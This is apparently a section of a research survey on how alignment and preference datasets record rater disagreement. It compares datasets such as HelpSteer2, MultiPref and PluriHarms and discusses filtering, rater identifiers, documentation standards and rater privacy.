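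Models may also express uncertainty differently from people. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents*, people called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while the two model raters called one for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. Someone who used only the models' labels would conclude that nearly every conversation had a clear winner. Judged by agreement, though, a model looks like a reasonable substitute for one person, since the models agreed with people 59% of the time and people agreed with each other only 47% of the time (kappa 0.19).

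### The case for model raters

Even with these flaws, model raters allow experiments that would otherwise be too expensive. Bas and Novak evaluated 50,000 responses on three measures, which requires 150,000 ratings. If each took a person one minute, the work would take 2,500 hours and cost $30,000 at the $12 an hour that *Persona-Guided LLM Agents* reports for its raters. Models also make it practical to improve a codebook during a project, because researchers can relabel everything after they change a rule.

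A model rater can also be more consistent than people. The Swedish teachers matched only a quarter of their own earlier Bloom labels, and a model at temperature 0 will usually do much better. Other researchers can repeat the labeling if they have the prompt and the same version of the model, so an open model such as gpt-oss-20b is safer than one that a company may withdraw. Researchers can also easily test a model on hundreds of pairs that differ only in politeness or length, which would exhaust a human rater.

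Researchers can combine model and human labels by having a model label everything and people label a random sample. Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 replies as sycophantic. In a random sample of 300 of those replies, the model labels 31% as sycophantic and people label 22%. The model's rate in the sample is 9 percentage points higher than the human rate, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 replies is 30 − 9 = 21%.

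The benefit depends on how closely the model's labels match human labels on individual replies. If they differ on 15% of the sample, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, hardly better than the 2.4 points from using the 300 human labels alone. If they differ on 9%, the minimum possible given these totals, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points. Achieving that with human labels alone would take about twice as many of them.

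## What alignment datasets record about disagreement

Many alignment datasets contain only the final label, without the individual ratings that produced it. Users can still train a probe or a reward model (a model that learns to score replies as the raters would) on these datasets, but they can't verify the stated agreement among raters. They also can't check a label against new raters or combine the votes under a different rule.

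### What a user needs

| What the dataset records | What a user can compute from it |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | Any agreement statistic, the split on each item, and the label under another voting rule |
| A stable identifier for each rater | How strict each rater is, and whether a result depends on particular raters |
| The codebook and its versions | Whether agreement rose when a rule changed, and how well new raters reproduce the labels |
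| Raters' backgrounds | Whether groups of people apply the label differently |
| The treatment of ties and discarded ratings | Agreement before filtering |
| Repeat ratings by the same person | How much of the disagreement comes from slips |

Individual ratings and rater identifiers can overturn a published conclusion. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored eight systems on 290 prompts. The researchers first reported correlations of about 0.17 between raters, which they called low but positive agreement. When they reanalyzed the individual ratings, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, because one rater's average score was 4.35 and another's was 2.86. The differences between systems were far too large to be luck when compared with the leftover variation in the scores (p < 10⁻¹⁶). But the raters also favored different systems, and the differences were not statistically significant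 when compared with that variation (p = 0.76), so three other people might have ranked the systems differently. The second test requires knowing who gave each score.

Annotator identifiers can also help locate the cause of low agreement. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments that leave a premise unstated. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches, although everyone followed the same guidelines. The researchers traced most of this variation to who rated each batch. Without identifiers, they might have attributed it to the texts or the guidelines.

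Data on raters' backgrounds require more caution. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm, and recorded 10 demographic traits and 21 psychological measures for each person. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores. Most of the traits tested were statistically significant, but the model seems to treat each person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effects of that person's traits. The 15,000 ratings come from only 100 people, so the tests probably overstate how certain those effects are. Because every rater judged every prompt, other researchers can redo the analysis with a model that accounts for differences between individual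 raters.

Researchers have to plan some of these records before collection starts, because they can't add them once the raters have left. Ghafouri and colleagues list what different checks require: repeating items in separate sessions to find opinions that don't last, rewording items to find sensitivity to phrasing, presenting items in random order to find order effects, and using several items per construct to find people who understand it differently.

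### Nine datasets compared

Two datasets from 2022 set the early pattern of having one person label most or all comparisons. OpenAI's raters compared replies to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that these raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that only one person labeled most comparisons, to save money. OpenAI didn't publish the comparisons, but Anthropic published its own, known as HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. Each item has one rater, so users of the dataset can't measure agreement without collecting new ratings.

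*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25 among its new raters, who agreed with the original choices 59% of the time. Anthropic had reported 63% agreement between its researchers and crowdworkers. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) describes an audit that sorted replies into unhelpful, harmful and acceptable. A second round of labeling on 400 of those replies gave a kappa of 0.50 but nearly the same totals (184 and 183 unhelpful, for example). The researchers took the stable totals as a sign of reliability, but a kappa of 0.50 implies that about 120 of the 400 replies got a different label the second time.

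Later datasets record more. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset with scores for helpfulness and four other qualities. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which contains comparisons between replies. MultiPref, from the research institute Ai2, contains judgments by experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs of replies. PRISM contains the opinions of 1,500 people in 75 countries about their own conversations with chatbots. Google's DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and Meta's Community Alignment contains preferences from people in five countries.

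| Dataset | Ratings per item | Agreement | Individual ratings public | Rater identifiers | Rater background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 1 | 63%, researchers with crowdworkers | Yes, one per item | No | No |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Usually 1 | 73% | No | No | Summary only |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 3–5 | Weighted kappa 0.79 after filtering | Yes, in a later release | No | No |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 3–5 | Weighted kappa 0.89 after filtering | Up to three per item | No | Summary only |
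| MultiPref (2024) | 4 | Weighted kappa 0.27, all ratings | Yes | Yes | Expert or crowdworker |
| PRISM (2024) | 1 | Impossible to compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DICES (2023) | More than 60 | Users can compute it by group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PluriHarms (2026) | 100 | Users can compute it for every prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, with psychological measures |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Usually 1, at least 10 for some prompts | Users can compute it for the shared prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

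HelpSteer3-Preference's kappa is more than three times MultiPref's, but it covers only the ratings kept after filtering, so the agreement column can't be used to rank the raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2 and calculated agreement for it and MultiPref with every rating included. The weighted kappas were much closer, at 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref.

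The datasets also differ in how many people rate each item. PluriHarms has enough raters to estimate how opinion is divided on each prompt, but it covers only 150 prompts. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 items, with at most three usable opinions on each. PRISM records many details about its raters, but no two of them judged the same conversation, so researchers can use it to study how consistent each person is but not whether two people would agree about a reply.

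### MultiPref: what identifiers make possible

Huang and colleagues, whose reliability-weighted training is described earlier, found very few public datasets with several ratings per item. They used two, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which differ in what they record about the raters.

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of replies, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset includes how long each rater took, whether the preference was clear or slight, and separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It also identifies all 227 raters. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) suggests using MultiPref to study disagreement as well as to train models.

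Response times illustrate why rater identifiers matter. People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, but some people are fast at everything. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated raters who worked at different speeds, then used response times to help predict their choices. The method predicted 80.8% of choices correctly when it compared times only within each rater. When it pooled everyone's times, accuracy fell to 71.0%, below the 76.9% it reached without them. Pooling made no real difference when the simulated raters all worked at the same speed. On MultiPref itself, response times helped only slightly, perhaps because they include the time raters spent on other questions about each pair.

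Another use is to compare groups of raters, as *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) does for MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers. MultiPref's creators had assumed that raters within each group don't vary, but the two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time. Each group has only two votes per pair, so about half of the expert labels depend on a rule for split votes. The table shows how often the two groups chose opposite winners under five rules, where A and B are the two replies.

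| Rule for split votes | Opposite winners |
|---|---|
| Call every split a tie | 2.5% |
| Leave out pairs on which either group split | 9.2% |
| Choose B over a tie, and a tie over A | 9.4% |
| Choose A over a tie, and a tie over B | 16.8% |
| Choose A over B, and B over a tie | 29.8% |

These percentages come from the same votes, so a dataset that publishes only each group's winner, without the rule used to choose it, could make experts and crowdworkers look nearly interchangeable or deeply divided. The 9.2% is the easiest to interpret because it needs no rule, but it covers only the 2,885 pairs on which the members of each group all agreed with one another, and those pairs are probably easier than the rest.

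Jha also ranked the six models that wrote the replies, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowdworkers'. The rankings were identical, but mainly because the models' scores were far apart. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of scores, switching from one group's labels to the other's would have an 86% chance of changing at least one position. A stable ranking is even weaker evidence that the labels are reliable enough for probes or steering vectors, because these are built from the labels of individual items.

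### HelpSteer2: what missing identifiers prevent

HelpSteer2 has about as many ratings per item as MultiPref. Three people first scored each reply from 0 to 4, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it. Each item had an average of 3.41 raters, from a pool of about 1,000. The individual scores are now public, but nothing links one person's scores across items.

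Suppose three raters give a reply scores of 4, 4 and 2. The third rater may have noticed an error that the others missed, or may give everything low scores. A user can't tell which from these three scores alone, but could look up that person's other ratings if the dataset includes rater identifiers. If those ratings average two points below other people's scores for the same replies, the 2 is probably equivalent to a 4 from the others.

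Without rater identifiers, researchers also can't hold out raters. They can train a probe on some items and test it on others, but the same people may have labeled both. If a few prolific raters reward long answers, the probe can learn their habit and score higher on the test because of it. Holding out all of those raters' labels would reveal the problem.

Users also cannot review decisions about whom to exclude. Scale AI, which managed HelpSteer2's raters, removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy and people who consistently disagreed with others. Some were no doubt careless, but others may have consistently followed a stricter standard. Users could have checked for this if they had rater identifiers and the original ratings.

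Huang and colleagues had to treat each position in the list of ratings as one person. They found that the first three positions had higher average scores and less variation, while the fourth and fifth had larger gaps between the two replies. They took this as evidence that positions carry useful information about raters. HelpSteer2's procedure suggests another explanation. If the list keeps the order of collection, most fourth and fifth ratings exist because the first three people disagreed. Those positions would then differ because they contain harder items, whoever did the rating. The reliability scores for HelpSteer2 therefore can't show which people are reliable.

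Anonymous ratings also affect the agreement statistic. HelpSteer2 uses Cohen's kappa because its many raters seldom rated the same set of items. But Cohen's formula estimates chance agreement from the rating habits of two particular people, and here the "first rater" is someone different on each item. Krippendorff's alpha, which pools all ratings and allows missing ones, would have suited this design better.

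### How filtering raises agreement

The NVIDIA team reports agreement at several stages, so the effect of filtering is unusually easy to follow. While collecting HelpSteer2, the team also asked raters to compare the two replies directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes these comparisons.

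| Data | Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | First ratings | 0.465 |
| | After clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping the three closest ratings | 0.706 |
| | After removing about 10% of items with wide disagreement | 0.791 |
| Direct comparisons | All ratings | 0.489 |
| | After keeping the three closest ratings and removing 10% of pairs | 0.843 |
| | After removing the 22% of pairs with an average near zero | 0.878 |

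Part of the first increase may be real improvement, because the team clarified the guidelines during collection. But it made several changes at once, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. About half of all HelpSteer2 ratings were left out of the dataset.

Keeping only the closest ratings raises agreement even when the ratings are random. Suppose five people label each reply sycophantic or not by flipping a coin. At least three of the five will always match, so keeping the three closest ratings raises kappa from 0 to 1, even though the labels are still random. The effect is weaker with more than two options, and HelpSteer2 had extra ratings only for some items, but keeping the closest ratings still raises agreement.

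The final step removes pairs whose average rating rounds to zero. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, so the pair is dropped even though two of three people preferred the first reply. Skipping this step changes the kappa, which affects comparisons between datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* lists a kappa of 0.890 for its own data and 0.878 for the 9,125 pairs in the older dataset. Both sets include pairs that round to zero, but the older paper reports 0.878 for the 7,118 pairs left after removing them. With those pairs included, the older dataset's kappa is 0.843.

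Whether filtering improves a steering vector depends on the kind of error. The table uses the same 400 replies as the earlier comparison between random errors and those of a rater who mistakes compliments for sycophancy. Now two such raters label every reply, and the researchers keep only the replies that both raters label the same way.

| | One rater, no filter | Two raters, only agreed labels |
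|---|---|---|
| Random errors: wrong labels | 80 of 400 (20%) | 16 of 272 (6%) |
| Random errors: learned vector | 0.60v | 0.88v |
| Errors on compliments: wrong labels | 80 of 400 (20%) | 64 of 368 (17%) |
| Errors on compliments: learned vector | 0.71v + 0.48u | 0.76v + 0.58u |
| Errors on compliments: angle from v | 34° | 38° |

Filtering removes most of the random errors but few of the errors on compliments, because the raters usually make that mistake together. Worse, it discards some replies that a rater had labeled correctly, which were the evidence against the mistake. The vector then points slightly further toward compliments, even though the raters agree perfectly on the remaining labels.

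Filtering also changes which items the target is learned from. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, then examined a sample of these pairs from each dataset for causes, of which a pair could have several. Length was the most common cause, found in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors in the replies for 14% and 24%. In MultiPref, 16% involved a refusal on safety grounds.

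They conclude that most disagreements reflect preferences, not mistakes by raters. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes by reading the replies, and their own kappa for these judgments was just under 0.6. Two replies can differ in length without length being why people disagreed. Still, filtering out disagreements will tend to remove close calls, including some about how cautious a model should be. A sycophancy dataset filtered the same way would keep the obvious flattery and lose many of the replies that could be either flattery or tact. Since the test items usually pass through the same filter, a probe could score well without being tested on those cases.

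Filtering may produce better reward models. *HelpSteer2* reports that a reward model trained on its data chose the better reply 88.8% of the time on a standard benchmark, compared with 66.1% for one trained on the original HelpSteer, which had a single rater per item. The newer data also contained replies from stronger models, so filtering explains at most part of the improvement. Such benchmarks also need a designated right answer for each pair, which favors models trained on clear cases.

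Researchers can keep disputed items and use the disagreement in training. For MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracted the losing reply's total from the winning reply's, and divided by the number of raters. Three clear votes for a reply and one slight vote against it give (3 − 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.625. They then trained a reward model to score the two replies further apart when raters agreed more. This model scored three points higher on a newer benchmark than one trained the ordinary way, and the method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Because each pair needs four ratings instead of one, the method used about 2.8 times as many ratings to reach the same score.

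### Documentation standards

Proposals for recording this information date back to at least 2018. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) list questions for a dataset's creators to answer, including who collected the data, how they cleaned it and whether they kept the raw version. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) ask for the backgrounds of the raters and of the people who wrote the guidelines. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to meeting the needs described here. Its questions cover how the creators chose and paid raters, whether they analyzed disagreement, and how individual answers relate to the released labels.

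A document that answers these questions can't replace the ratings. Users can learn from it that the team removed outliers, but they can't calculate agreement with the outliers included. The proposals are most useful for facts that a table of ratings doesn't contain, such as how raters were trained.

In three of the four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, raters mostly expressed fairly strong preferences, but in the multilingual part, preferences clustered around zero. HelpSteer3-Preference suggests two reasons: a different company managed the multilingual raters, and the prompts came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations that may be easier. Neither reason explains the difference by itself. Scale AI, which managed the raters for the other three parts, also managed those for HelpSteer2-Preference, where preferences clustered around zero. The coding prompts also came from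 ShareGPT, yet they drew strong preferences. Perhaps Scale AI changed how it trained raters between the two projects. Dated copies of the training material would show whether it did.

Dataset creators follow the proposals unevenly. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks for documentation with new datasets and recommends formats including datasheets and data statements. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Every suggested section was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Even a complete description can omit statistics on agreement between annotators. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on training from human feedback. Most of those papers' methods sections contained no agreement statistics.

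### Cost, privacy and risk to raters

Collecting several ratings per item is expensive, and if new items are cheap and rating errors are random, single ratings on more items are better for training. Suppose a team can afford 10,000 ratings, and each rater makes random errors 20% of the time. A steering vector trained on one rating for each of 10,000 items is about as precise as one trained on 3,600 error-free items. With three ratings for each of 3,333 items, a majority vote reduces the error rate to about 10%, but the vector is only as precise as one trained on about 2,100 error-free items.

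Datasets with one rating per item can't show whether the errors are random, but a team doesn't have to rate everything twice to find out. For 10,000 items, it could collect one rating for each and a second for a random 500, which adds 5% to the number of ratings. An estimated kappa of 0.60 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.67. Using models for some of the ratings could save enough money to pay for the second ones. Miranda reports that a reward model trained on about 37% of MultiPref's human ratings, with model ratings for the rest, was better than one trained on human ratings alone.

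Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing everything. PluriHarms records traits such as age, income, religion, political affiliation and sexual orientation, and each person's opinions on 150 sensitive prompts. Seven traits with four possible answers each have 16,384 combinations, so most of 100 raters will have a unique one. A colleague who knows that someone took part might recognize their record at once, though a stranger couldn't easily put a name to it. Written explanations add to the risk because people mention their jobs and experiences.

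Identifiers taken straight from the platform can also be dangerous. *Mechanical Turk is Not Anonymous* (Lease, Hullman and colleagues, 2013) showed that workers' identifiers on Amazon's crowdwork platform could lead to public Amazon profiles, some with names and photographs. Workers could also lose work if a low reliability score is attached to such an identifier, even if the score came from a minority standard and not from carelessness.

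These risks don't justify removing identifiers altogether, because a team can give each rater a random code that appears in no other dataset and still allows every calculation described above. HelpSteer2 could have used such codes without publishing anything about who its raters were. Raters' backgrounds are harder to protect, because the details that identify people are often the ones that explain disagreement. Teams can publish broad age bands instead of exact ages, leave out traits they don't need, or let researchers apply for the full records under an agreement not to identify anyone. A team should tell raters before they start which of these steps it will take, because it can't recall a dataset once others have copied it.
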